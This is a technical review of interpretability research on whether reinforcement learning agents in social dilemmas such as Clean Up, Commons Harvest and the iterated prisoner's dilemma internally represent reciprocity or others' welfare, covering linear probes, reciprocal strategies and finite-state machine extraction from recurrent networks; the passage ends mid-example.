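# Do reinforcement learning agents in social dilemmas internally represent reciprocity and others' welfare?

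## Social dilemmas, learning agents and probes

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to increase the reward it can expect. When several agents learn in the same world and each could gain at the others' expense, some learn to cooperate, to retaliate against a partner that doesn't, and later to cooperate with that partner again. This behavior can look like keeping score, bearing a grudge, or looking after the others. Researchers can investigate whether anything inside the agent's network corresponds to those descriptions, because they can read every number in the network while it runs.

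Few studies appear to have searched the activations of agents from sequential social dilemmas for representations of another agent's reward. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in their field. Most of the evidence comes from cooperative games, single-agent tasks and language models, and bears on the question only indirectly.

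### The dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the player's payoff first and the co-player's second.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
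| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the co-player does. It yields 5 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the co-player defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

The four payoffs have standard letters: R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1), S for cooperating with a defector (0) and T for defecting on a cooperator (5). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when

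- R > P and R > S,
- 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other (here 6 against 5),
- and either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear.

The prisoner's dilemma gives players two motives to defect, greed and fear. Players have no earlier move to reciprocate if they play only once, but when the same pair plays repeatedly, each can base its move on what the other did before. Tit-for-tat, for example, copies the co-player's last move.

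In the payoff table, cooperating is a single move. Leibo and colleagues argued that outside such tables it is a course of behaviour, and that the label belongs to a whole policy, the learned function that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. Their sequential social dilemma is a game played over many time steps in a shared world. In Gathering, one of their two games, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other agent. They class a policy as cooperative if its firing rate is below one threshold, defecting if it is above a second, higher threshold, and neither if it falls between the two. They then play cooperative and defecting policies against each other and use the long-run returns as R, P, S and T. The game counts as a sequential social dilemma if these values satisfy the inequalities.

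*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines social dilemmas with more than two players by comparing the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Players must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than a lone cooperator earns among defectors. Defectors must also earn more than cooperators when there are few cooperators (fear), many cooperators (greed), or both.

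Researchers studying a sequential dilemma have to define "the co-player has defected", by a threshold or a count, before they can search an agent's network for it. This step is unnecessary in the table game, where the players' moves show who defected.

### Three games in current use

Three games recur in this work, all from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent worlds. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the suite, and Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded it to more than 50 worlds in *Melting Pot 2.0*. The other agents in these games are called co-players. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, prefer this word to "opponents" when interests only partly conflict.

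In Clean Up, seven players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. A river some distance away gathers pollution at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as the pollution rises, and stop growing past a certain level. In the 2018 version by Hughes and colleagues, which had five players, each episode begins just beyond that level, so no apples grow until someone cleans the river. Cleaning earns no direct reward and works only at close range, so a player has to leave the apples to do it. A player contributes by cleaning and defects by staying in the orchard while others clean. A player can also zap another out of the game for 50 steps.

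In Commons Harvest, by contrast, players cooperate by holding back from eating apples. An eaten apple regrows with a probability per step of 0.025 if at least three apples remain within a radius of two squares, 0.005 if two remain, 0.001 if one remains, and zero if none remain. The average wait is therefore 40, 200 or 1,000 steps in the first three cases, and in the last the apple never regrows. A lone player has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but when others are present, each player has a reason to take it before someone else does.

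In both games, the agent receives an 88-by-88-pixel colour image covering 11 by 11 squares: nine rows in front of it, its own row, one row behind, and five columns to either side. It cannot see co-players outside this area, and it has to work out from the pixels who has just cleaned and who has just eaten.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma "in the matrix" puts the payoff table above into a world of this kind. Two players walk around collecting green "cooperate" and red "defect" tokens, and each starts with one of each. When one player hits the other with an interaction beam, the game uses each player's share of green tokens as its probability of cooperating and gives each the resulting expected payoff. If one player has collected four more green tokens and the other four more red ones, the first cooperates with probability 5/6 and earns about 0.7, while the second cooperates with probability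 1/6 and earns about 4.0. The inventories then reset and play continues, usually for more than 50 encounters per episode once the agents have some training. Neither player can see the other's inventory, so an agent must watch which tokens the co-player collects or infer what the co-player held from its own payoff afterwards.

Gathering and the 2018 version of Clean Up are now outdated, but researchers still train on Melting Pot. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses just these three games from release 2.4.0, with the open-field variant of Commons Harvest. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) also test their method on the suite in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses 26 entries to a Melting Pot contest across 51 test scenarios. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025)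 rebuilt nine such environments and report training at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot's own baselines. Their agents receive a grid of object codes instead of pixels, and their prisoner's dilemma follows Melting Pot's eight-player "Arena" variant. They measure contribution in Clean Up by the number of water tiles cleaned, and restraint in Commons Harvest by the number of apples left standing.

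Ordinary self-interested agents mostly fail at these games. The baseline agents of Hughes and colleagues did not reach a good collective outcome in either Cleanup or Harvest. In the Clean Up tests of Agapiou and colleagues, only agents trained on the group's shared reward did significantly better than random play. If an agent cleans at all, and so has cleaning it could withdraw, someone has probably modified its reward or its training partners.

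### What an agent carries from one step to the next

The baseline agent of Agapiou and colleagues is a recurrent actor-critic, a common design in this research. At each time step t, it does the following.

1. A small image-processing network turns the current observation oₜ into a short vector eₜ.
2. A recurrent layer of 128 units, of a type called LSTM, combines eₜ with what it kept from the step before: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, eₜ). Learned gates set how much of the old content survives.
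3. The action head, a linear layer, gives each possible action a score, and the agent draws its action from the resulting probabilities: π(a | hₜ) = softmax(W hₜ + c).
4. The value head, also linear, outputs V(hₜ), an estimate of the reward that the agent itself will collect from here on, with later rewards counting for less.

The action head is the actor and the value head is the critic. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely, and if worse, less likely. The vector hₜ is the hidden state, or the part of it that matters most here. (Strictly, an LSTM passes on two vectors, its output and an inner cell state, and a study should report which of them it read.)

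If a co-player left the river 60 steps ago and is now out of view, that fact can reach the agent's next action only through its memory, hₜ₋₁. The current image does not show it, and the trained weights cannot hold it because they are the same in every episode, whoever the co-players are. The agents of Leibo and colleagues (2017) had no such memory. They mapped the present frame straight to action values, so their actions could not depend on a co-player's past behaviour except through what was on the screen.

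The exception is an environment whose current state shows what agents did earlier. A filthy river is evidence that nobody has cleaned it, though not of who shirked. In another Melting Pot game, Allelopathic Harvest, avatars take on the colour of the berry they last planted, so other agents can see what they last planted. A clean test for memory therefore compares two episodes with the same present image but different pasts, since any difference in behaviour must then come from memory.

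How far back that memory can usefully reach depends on training. Agapiou and colleagues split episodes into 100-step segments for learning, so the error signal presumably travels back no more than 100 steps. In the matrix game, with 50 encounters per 1,000 steps, that covers about five encounters. An agent may still carry older information, but its training would have done little to encourage this.

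### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a linear model that a researcher trains on frozen hidden states to predict a chosen variable. Let yₜ be the variable, for instance the number of river tiles a particular co-player has cleaned in the last 100 steps. The simulator's log supplies its true value at every step. The probe's prediction is

ŷₜ = w·hₜ + b

and training picks the vector w and the number b that minimise the squared error Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)², usually with a penalty on large entries of w. For a yes-or-no variable, the same sum passes through a logistic function and comes out as a probability. On a 128-unit memory the whole probe has 129 adjustable numbers, and the agent's own weights stay as they were.

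The researcher then tests the probe on whole episodes that were not used to train it. Neighbouring steps of an episode are nearly identical, so if the steps were split at random, the probe could score well just by recognising steps similar to those it trained on. A good score means little unless it beats suitable baselines, such as the same probe applied to the current image alone or to the memory of an untrained copy of the network. A variable is decodable if the probe predicts it better than these baselines do.

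The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a more powerful model might compute the answer itself from simpler information in the hidden state. The baseline agent gives a further reason, since its action head is also linear and could directly use whatever a linear probe can read from hₜ.

An agent need not use the information that a probe detects, and claims about agents tend to go beyond the evidence on this point. Poupart and colleagues describe linear probes as a widely used way to detect learned concepts, but they also warn of "interpretability illusions" and call for modest claims. Three claims in particular need to be distinguished.

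*The variable is decodable.* A probe can find the information, but it may be there for reasons unrelated to choosing actions. Agapiou and colleagues gave their baseline agent an extra training objective that makes its memory states at nearby moments easy to tell apart. Such an objective can fill the memory with detail that the agent never uses to make decisions.

*The variable is causally used.* Altering it inside the network changes the agent's actions in the way its meaning predicts. For example, raising the stored record of a co-player's cleaning makes the agent go back to the river. Only an intervention on the running network can establish this, however high a probe scores.

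*The agent cares about the variable.* This is a claim about what the agent's behaviour promotes. An agent that cares about a co-player's reward gives up some of its own to raise it, even when it gets nothing back. An agent can use a variable without caring about it in this sense. A competitor may track a rival's prospects to ruin them, and an agent in Clean Up might estimate how many apples a neighbour is about to eat to get there first. Caring behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the variable can be decoded. An agent trained on shared reward may have learned to clean as a fixed habit, with no running estimate of anyone's welfare in its memory.

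### An agent stops cleaning

Suppose an agent has been cleaning the river while one co-player stayed among the apples. If the agent then walks to the orchard and starts eating, it looks like retaliation. Each of the following contents of its hidden state would produce the same behavior.

| What the hidden state might carry | Why the agent would stop |
|---|---|
| A record of this co-player's contributions | It answers low contributions with its own: direct reciprocity |
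| An image score, a reputation number that falls when the co-player refuses to help anyone | It withholds help from players with low scores: indirect reciprocity |
| The co-player's type, here "free-rider" | In training, cleaning alongside this type paid badly |
| A forecast that the co-player will stay in the orchard | The apples will be gone unless the agent goes now |
| The co-player's reward, past or expected | It stops providing for someone who already has more |
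| The agent's own expected reward | Cleaning has ceased to pay, for whatever reason |
| The state of the river, or the time since cleaning began | The water is clean enough, or the shift is over |

The last row has real examples in Melting Pot, where some scripted bots alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 steps of eating, whatever the other players do. If one of these bots is placed with a free-rider, its scheduled switch to eating will look like retaliation. Another bot cleans whenever at least two other players are cleaning. Its behaviour looks like conditional cooperation, but its rule depends on what the others do and has no term for their rewards.

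In the episode just described, nearly all these variables move together. The co-player who has not cleaned has a poor record, a poor reputation and the type of a free-rider. It will probably stay where it is, and it has eaten more, which lowers the return the agent can expect. A probe trained for any one of these variables would therefore owe part of its score to the others. The first two rows are especially hard to separate in Clean Up, because a clean river benefits everyone and a player cannot clean for one neighbour and refuse another. Separating them requires a game with a choice of partners, like the eight-player version of the matrix game. The record is easier to separate from the forecast, because the experimenter can introduce a habitual free-rider that has just started cleaning and will continue for the next hundred steps.

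## What a reciprocal strategy has to remember

A reciprocal player's moves depend on what its partner has done. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, only memory links one round to the next, so a reciprocal player needs at least two memory states that lead to different moves. Two states are enough for most well-known strategies, and some of these two-state strategies keep no usable record of the partner's last move.

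### Four probabilities

A memory-one strategy chooses each move from the result of the previous round alone. With C for cooperation and D for defection, a round can end in four ways, so four numbers describe the strategy:

(p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD)

Each number is the probability that the player cooperates next. The subscript gives the player's own last move, then the partner's. The opening move needs a separate rule, and every strategy below starts by cooperating.

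- Tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0), copies the partner's last move and ignores its own.
- Win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0.
- Grim, (1, 0, 0, 0), cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for good.
- Generous tit-for-tat, (1, q, 1, q), is tit-for-tat with a probability q of cooperating after a defection.

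Generosity matters when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two take turns defecting until another mistake happens to stop them. Forgiveness ends the cycle, but too much of it makes defection profitable, and the payoffs set the limit. Suppose a partner defects once against a generous player and then goes back to cooperating. It gains T − R = 2 immediately. In the next round the generous player defects with probability 1 − q, which costs the partner R − S = 3. The single defection brings no profit as long as 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1/3. A partner that defects in every round earns 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average. That beats the 3 of mutual cooperation only if q is above 1/2. The lower limit decides:

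q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3

With these payoffs, then, generous tit-for-tat is (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3). (The calculation gives later rounds the same weight as the present one.)

### Counting the states

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of memory states, an action for each, and rules for moving between them. A deterministic memory-one strategy needs only two states, "cooperate" and "defect". It doesn't need a separate record of its own last move, because the state it was in already settled that move. Only the transition rules differ:

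- Tit-for-tat moves to the state that matches the partner's last move.
- Win-stay lose-shift stays where it is if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected.
- Grim leaves "cooperate" at the partner's first defection and never returns.

Generous tit-for-tat also needs only two states if only its choice of action is random. The player always cooperates in the state that follows the partner's cooperation, and cooperates with probability 1/3 in the state that follows a defection.

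Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its partner defects twice in a row, needs three states: no recent defection, one, and two or more. No two of them can merge, because only the third leads to defection, and the first two lead to different moves if the partner defects next. The strategy would still cooperate from the first state but would defect from the second.

A strategy whose four probabilities all differ needs four states, because its own last move was drawn at random and cannot be inferred from its earlier state. The trained baseline agent of Agapiou and colleagues draws its action after computing its hidden state, so its memory does not record the action unless the next observation shows the result or the designers feed the action back in as an input.

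An agent also has to remember more as the group grows. To play tit-for-tat with each of six co-players separately, it has to remember whether each one last cooperated or defected, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. If it used image scores, it would also have to store one number per co-player.

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) restrict their prisoner's dilemma to memory-one players, which remember only the previous round. They rely on a 2012 proof by William Press and Freeman Dyson that longer memory brings no advantage, but that proof concerns scores against a given short-memory opponent. Training could still reward a longer memory in an agent that meets many kinds of partner and has to work out which kind it is facing.

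### What a probe should find

Suppose each of these machines plays a partner that chooses every move by tossing a fair coin. After each round, a researcher reads the machine's updated state and tries to recover the partner's last move from it. A random partner is useful because none of its moves can be predicted from the others.

In tit-for-tat, the state equals both the partner's last move and the agent's own next move. Probes for the two moves therefore train on identical labels and end up with identical weights. More data from the same games would not help separate them, because the two variables never differ. The evidence would equally support the claim that the agent remembers what its partner did and the claim that it has decided what to do.

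Win-stay lose-shift gives the opposite result. Let s be the probability that the machine is in "cooperate" before a round. The machine keeps its state if the partner cooperates and switches if the partner defects, so the probability that it is in "cooperate" afterwards is s in the first case and 1 − s in the second. When s = 1/2, these probabilities are equal, and the new state holds no information about the partner's last move.

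The machine reaches s = 1/2 by itself. If the partner cooperates with probability c, the value after one round is

s′ = cs + (1 − c)(1 − s), and therefore s′ − 1/2 = (2c − 1)(s − 1/2)

If the partner flips a fair coin, 2c − 1 is zero, so s is exactly 1/2 after the first round. From the second round on, a probe for the partner's last move scores 50%, which is chance. If the partner cooperates at random nine times in ten, the distance from 1/2 shrinks by a fifth each round, and the probe eventually has no information to decode either.

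The partner's last move still determines each transition, and reversing that move would reverse the machine's next action. Each defection switches the state, so the machine cooperates exactly when the partner has defected an even number of times so far. A probe for whether that number is even would score 100%.

The researcher can recover the partner's last move by also knowing the machine's own previous move, because the machine switches moves if the partner defected and repeats its move if the partner cooperated. A linear probe cannot make this comparison, because no threshold on a weighted sum of two yes-or-no values can separate the cases where they differ from the cases where they match. But the researcher can fit one probe to the rounds after the machine cooperated and another to the rounds after it defected. Each probe then recovers the partner's move perfectly, and the two have weights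 of opposite sign.

| Strategy | States | What the state carries | Partner's last move, read from the state | The same, guessed from the agent's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | Partner's last move | 100% | 100% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2 | Partner's last move | 100% | 83% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3 | Defections in a row, up to two | 100% | 75% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 | Whether the number of defections is even | 50% | 50% |
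| Grim, after many rounds | 2 | Whether the partner has ever defected | 50% | 50% |

Tit-for-two-tats is a better place to look for a record of the partner than tit-for-tat, because its next move doesn't reveal everything stored in its state. It cooperates in three rounds out of four against the random partner, and a third of those rounds follow a defection. The partner's last move can be guessed correctly 75% of the time from the strategy's next move, and every time from its state.

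All these figures describe the smallest machine that plays the strategy. A trained network with 128 units may hold more information, because it receives the last round's result as input and may not have erased it yet. If a probe finds the partner's last move in a network that plays win-stay lose-shift, it has probably found this leftover input, since the strategy doesn't need the move once the state has been updated. Researchers can avoid mistaking leftover input for memory the strategy needs by recovering the smallest machine from the network.

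### Reciprocators for spatial games

In a spatial game, a single step rarely counts as cooperation or defection, so a reciprocal agent has to keep some measure of its partner's behavior. Researchers have built several such agents, each using a different measure.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used a game called Coins, in which two players collect coins of two colours on a 5-by-5 board. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. They argue that an agent without memory cannot maintain cooperation in Coins, because the current frame contains no information about past behaviour. Zhou and colleagues cite a later finding by Khan and colleagues that the current state often does indicate past actions. If so, a probe may succeed in Coins from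 the current board alone, so the current-image baseline is essential there.

A spatial version of grim shows why a plain record of actions works badly. It defects forever once its partner takes any action that its own cooperative policy would not have taken. There are many harmless ways to walk to a coin, so a harmless move triggers defection almost at once. Two such agents earned 2 points each per game of Coins, the same as two defectors, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators.

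Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore measure the value of a partner's act. Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, has two policies from self-play: a cooperative one, for which both players received the sum of the rewards, and a defecting one, for which each received its own. During a game it estimates at every step

Dₜ = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*)

where s is now the state of the game, a is the partner's actual action, a* is the action the cooperative policy would have chosen, and Q is the partner's expected return if both players cooperate from then on. The agent adds these gains to a running tally. When the tally crosses a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, resets the tally to zero, and then cooperates again. Two of these agents earned 63 points each.

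The agent remembers only two numbers, the tally and the number of punishment steps remaining. The tally relates to the partner's welfare, but the agent uses it only to decide when to retaliate. Because the tally measures the partner's gain rather than the agent's loss, a partner that hurt the agent at its own expense would lower the tally. During the punishment, the agent adds nothing to the tally, whatever the partner does.

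Peysakhovich and Lerer also built an agent that has to remember much less, only its own past reward (*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, 2017). The agent follows a cooperative policy while its total reward so far is above a threshold, and a defecting policy while that total is below it. They use simulated games to set the threshold for each step, placing it between what the agent would have earned by then with a cooperative partner and what it would have earned with a defector.

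They tested it in Fishery, where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across. Fish hatch on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature fish 3, so cooperating means leaving the young fish for the partner. The agent kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it. A partner that had lost the agent's cooperation could regain it faster by giving the agent extra payoff, which they call "giving flowers to apologize".

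So an agent can retaliate and forgive without recording what its partner did or how its partner is faring. Win-stay lose-shift doesn't need such a record in the table game either, since it can choose each move from the agent's own payoffs alone.

An agent that judges its partner by its own rewards can fail to deter defection when harm is rare and random. In a version of the video game Pong, a player gains 1 point for scoring and the other loses 2. Peysakhovich and Lerer changed the penalty to 20 points with probability 0.1, which leaves the average the same. The agent can then concede five times and still have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of losing no reward. In games of 1,000 steps, partners of the reward-based agent earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating, whereas in the ordinary version they earned 3.3 points less. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat judges acts by their expected consequences,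 and defecting against it lowered a partner's score by 2.5 points, compared with 2.6 in the ordinary version.

Reciprocal Q-augmentation, a method that Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) present in *Cooperation without shared rewards via reciprocal Q-augmentation*, judges acts in this forward-looking way but never sees the partner's reward. After each move by the partner, the agent estimates the value of that move and subtracts it from the average value of the moves its own cooperative policy would have made. Its tally is

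Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + δₜ)

where δₜ is the shortfall. Past a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps. Because the tally cannot fall below zero, good conduct clears a partner's debt but never earns it credit. After a thousand generous moves the agent is as quick to retaliate as after none.

The value estimate behind δₜ has two parts, the agent's own expected return and a stand-in for the partner's. The agent computes the stand-in by running its own value function with the players' roles swapped, which estimates what it would earn in the partner's place. A separate recurrent network predicts how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take. That network's hidden state holds the forecast, while the agent's record of the partner's wrongs is a number stored outside it.

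When an agent with the switching rule played the prisoner's dilemma against a selfish learner, their joint payoff reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two selfish learners. The rule helped less in a small two-player version of Clean Up, where the joint payoff was 16 with switching, 18 with an agent that always cooperated, and 14 for two selfish learners. The error ranges for these Clean Up results overlap.

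### Reciprocity in the training reward

The agents described so far follow a hand-written switching rule. Two other designs include the measure of conduct in the reward during training, and the policy has to learn how to respond.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained "imitators" alongside an ordinary selfish learner. An imitator loses reward when its own recent "niceness" differs from the selfish learner's. One variant uses a hand-coded measure of niceness, which in Clean Up is the number of times a player has removed waste, with older acts counting for less. The other variant trains a network to estimate how much the selfish learner's action raises or lowers the imitator's own future return, compared with what that player usually does. The imitator then applies the same network to its own actions to estimate how they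 affect the selfish learner, on the assumption that the two players are interchangeable.

The learned measure gave sensible scores in Coins, averaging −0.35 over 100 episodes for actions that took the imitator's coin and almost exactly zero for actions that took the player's own coin or no coin. In Clean Up, Eccles and colleagues trained another model to predict everyone's actions and measured influence by the strength of that model's internal links. With the hand-coded measure, the selfish learner's influence on an imitator was 0.97, against about 0.3 between other pairs. With the learned measure, it was 0.35 against about 0.2. Imitators therefore respond to the player they are supposed to match, but we can't tell from recorded behaviour what an imitator's memory contains.

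The same problem arises with the "Reciprocators" of Zhou and colleagues, agents whose training uses an influence balance. This balance is how much the partner's actions have changed the Reciprocator's expected return, minus how much the Reciprocator's actions have changed the partner's. The Reciprocator earns extra reward for helping a partner with a positive balance and for harming one with a negative balance. Two Reciprocators soon learned to collect mainly their own coins. Only the training procedure calculates the balance, which requires access to the partner's rewards. The policy is recurrent and may have learned to track something similar, or it may have found a simpler cue that produces the same behaviour.

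Influence in this sense compares an action with what the partner was expected to do, so a partner that always cooperates ends up with an influence near zero despite its record of cooperation. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain a cycle in their prisoner's dilemma results. As the partner became reliably cooperative, the extra reward faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit it. The exploitation then turned the extra reward negative, which pushed the Reciprocator back to cooperation. A probe for "the partner has cooperated" and a probe for "I owe the partner" should therefore have clearly different outputs when the partner is reliably cooperative and the extra reward has faded.

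### Machines with known contents

The agents with explicit tallies could be used to test probes, because the tally's true value is known at every step. A researcher could build the tally into a recurrent network's state and check whether the probe picks it out from a list of rival variables. Training an ordinary network to imitate the agent would be easier but less reliable as a test, since the network can reproduce the behaviour while representing something other than the tally.

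Many probes would probably fail this test. In the table game, as long as the agent that remembers only its own reward cooperates, it earns 3 when the partner cooperates and 0 when the partner defects. Its total reward is therefore three times the number of the partner's cooperative moves, so a linear probe for the partner's record and one for the agent's own reward would both be perfect. Random penalties like those in the modified Pong game separate the agent's reward from the partner's record.

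Reciprocal Q-augmentation makes the point for welfare. In one experiment, Morri and colleagues gave the two players different payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Outcome for the partner | What the agent would earn in its place | What the partner really earns |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the agent | 4 | 9 |
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | 7 |
| Mutual defection | 1 | −2 |
| Agent exploits it | 0 | −4 |

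The agent can calculate only the middle column, but the two columns have a correlation of 0.99 across the four outcomes. If the outcomes are about equally common, a probe for the partner's real reward would score almost perfectly on an agent that has never observed that reward. To separate the two columns, an experimenter would need payoffs that rank the outcomes differently for the two players.

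### Help that nobody sees

All these designs need some sign of the partner's conduct, whether an observed action or a change in reward. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Malenfant and Richards, removes most of both kinds of sign. In its grid world, two agents each have a door to open but share a single key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and if both doors open, each agent receives 1 more and the episode ends. To get this extra reward, the agent that uses the key first has to drop it for the other. An agent sees only the nine squares around it, and when it picks up the key, it cannot tell whether the other agent left it there or nobody has held it yet.

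The task is fully cooperative because no agent loses by dropping the key, so it is not a social dilemma and bears on reciprocity only indirectly. It does limit what a memory could contain. The recipient gets conclusive evidence that it was helped only when the shared reward arrives, and by then the episode is over and it is too late to reciprocate. Before then, a probe for "the other agent left me this key" could detect only circumstantial evidence. For example, a key found late in the episode is more likely to have been carried by another agent, so the probe would have to be compared with a baseline that uses elapsed time.

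All the algorithms Malenfant and Richards tried had recurrent memory, and all opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Telling the agents whether their own door was open and whether they held the key did not help. When each agent's own last action was added to its input, a plain actor-critic did far better than random, though its success varied a great deal. The other algorithms tested with this input still failed.

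The agent lacked information about itself. A recurrent agent that draws its actions at random has no direct record of having dropped the key, so it cannot connect the drop with the reward that follows. A later correction to the learning rule, which uses only the agent's own policy, made the results steadier, again without any model of the other agent.

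## Reading a trained network as a finite-state machine

A recurrent network's hidden state is a vector of real numbers that rarely repeats exactly, but the network's behaviour may depend on only a few distinctions between histories of play. To find those distinctions, researchers convert the trained network into a finite-state machine and reduce it to as few states as they can without changing its moves.

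### When two histories count as the same

Two histories are equivalent for an agent if it would act the same way after both, whatever happens next. Let A(h) be the agent's move after history h, and let hz be that history followed by some continuation z, which may be empty. Then

h ≡ h′ exactly when A(hz) = A(h′z) for every z

The condition must cover every continuation because two histories can lead to the same move now but different moves later. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, cooperates after either no defection or one defection, but another defection makes it defect only in the second case. If an agent chooses its moves randomly, equivalent histories must give the same action probabilities.

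Each set of equivalent histories becomes one state. This idea comes from formal language theory, in which a machine reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, sets out the main result, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. A finite machine can recognise a language exactly when the possible histories fall into finitely many of these sets, and the smallest such machine has one state per set. The same reasoning applies to a deterministic strategy if "accept" and "reject" are replaced with "cooperate" and "defect".

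Some reciprocal strategies have infinitely many classes. An agent that answers every defection with two of its own has to remember how many it has left to make, and that number keeps growing if the partner keeps defecting. If the partner then switches to cooperating, an agent with three defections left will cooperate again in the fourth round, while one with four left will still defect. Each number of remaining defections therefore needs its own state.

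### From hidden states to a machine

Most extraction methods follow the same steps.

1. The researcher runs the network through many games and records the observation, hidden state and action at every step.
2. A discretising method sorts the hidden states into groups. Each group is a provisional state.
3. The researcher builds a table that gives the next state for every pair of state and observation. If a pair leads to different states on different occasions, the usual rule is to keep the most frequent one.
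4. A minimisation algorithm merges states that lead to the same actions under every continuation.
5. The researcher runs the machine and the network on new games and counts how often their moves agree. Marzouk recommends test sequences longer than those used for the extraction.

The methods differ mainly in the second step. The oldest method divides the range of every hidden unit into equal intervals, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. Clustering avoids this by grouping only the hidden states that occur. The popular k-means algorithm requires the number of groups in advance, so researchers usually set it too high and then remove the surplus by minimisation.

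Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, build the discrete states into the network itself. They train an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, and allow each unit in that layer only the values −1, 0 and +1. They train one such "quantised bottleneck" on the hidden states and another on the processed observations. They then insert both into the original network, so that everything the network carries from one step to the next passes through the discrete code. If the altered network plays worse, they train it further to match the original's action probabilities.

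They first tried the method on small memory tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. It recovered that machine in 11 of 12 settings. In the other, the altered network scored 98% instead of 100%, and the minimised machine had 50 states when 10 would have been enough. A small error in the discrete code can therefore make a strategy look much more complicated than it is.

On the Atari game Pong, the extracted machine had about 380 states before minimisation and, in most settings, three afterwards, one for each action. The next state depended only on the current observation, so this recurrent network was not using its memory. The machine for Bowling instead played a fixed opening and then a repeating loop, regardless of what was on the screen. Koul and colleagues say this was not obvious from watching the game.

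In a social dilemma, either result would show that the agent is not reciprocating based on memory of what others did. A Clean Up bot that cleans and eats on a fixed schedule would give a machine like the one for Bowling, and an agent that responds only to the dirt in view would give a machine like the one for Pong.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, first build a tree-shaped machine with a separate state for every prefix of every recorded sequence. They then shrink it by merging two states if the network gives the same output in both and the hidden states point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 1 − κ. They normally set κ to 0.01. When they raised κ to 0.5 in one test, the method merged states that should have stayed separate, and the resulting machine accepted only the empty string.

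The networks learned seven standard artificial languages, with rules such as "no three a's in a row". State merging, using 300 strings per language, found the correct machine for six languages in every run and for the seventh in three out of five runs. K-means also succeeded on those six but performed at about chance on the seventh.

All the networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes through the training data, but Merrill and Tsilivis kept training them for about 20 more. For six of the languages, the number of states left after merging tended to fall with further training. In one language, extracting a correct machine took far fewer strings after 20 passes than after two, although the network made no errors at either point. Networks that behave identically can therefore differ in how many near-duplicate states they keep. Merrill and Tsilivis tentatively suggest that the number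 of states falls because growing weights push the hidden units towards their extreme values. These networks were trained to classify strings from labelled examples, and agents trained on reward may not compress their memory in the same way.

Minimisation can also hide distinctions that the network represents. If a network distinguishes "my partner defected last round" from "my partner is a habitual defector" but would respond identically to both whatever happens next, the minimised machine has one state for the two. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, object to minimisation for this reason and start from the larger machine, applying only reductions that preserve the policy's key decision points. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that an agent can act like the extracted machine without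 working that way internally.

### A prisoner's dilemma example

Suppose a network with two memory units has learned to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The invented values below show its hidden state after six short histories. Each history lists the partner's moves in order.

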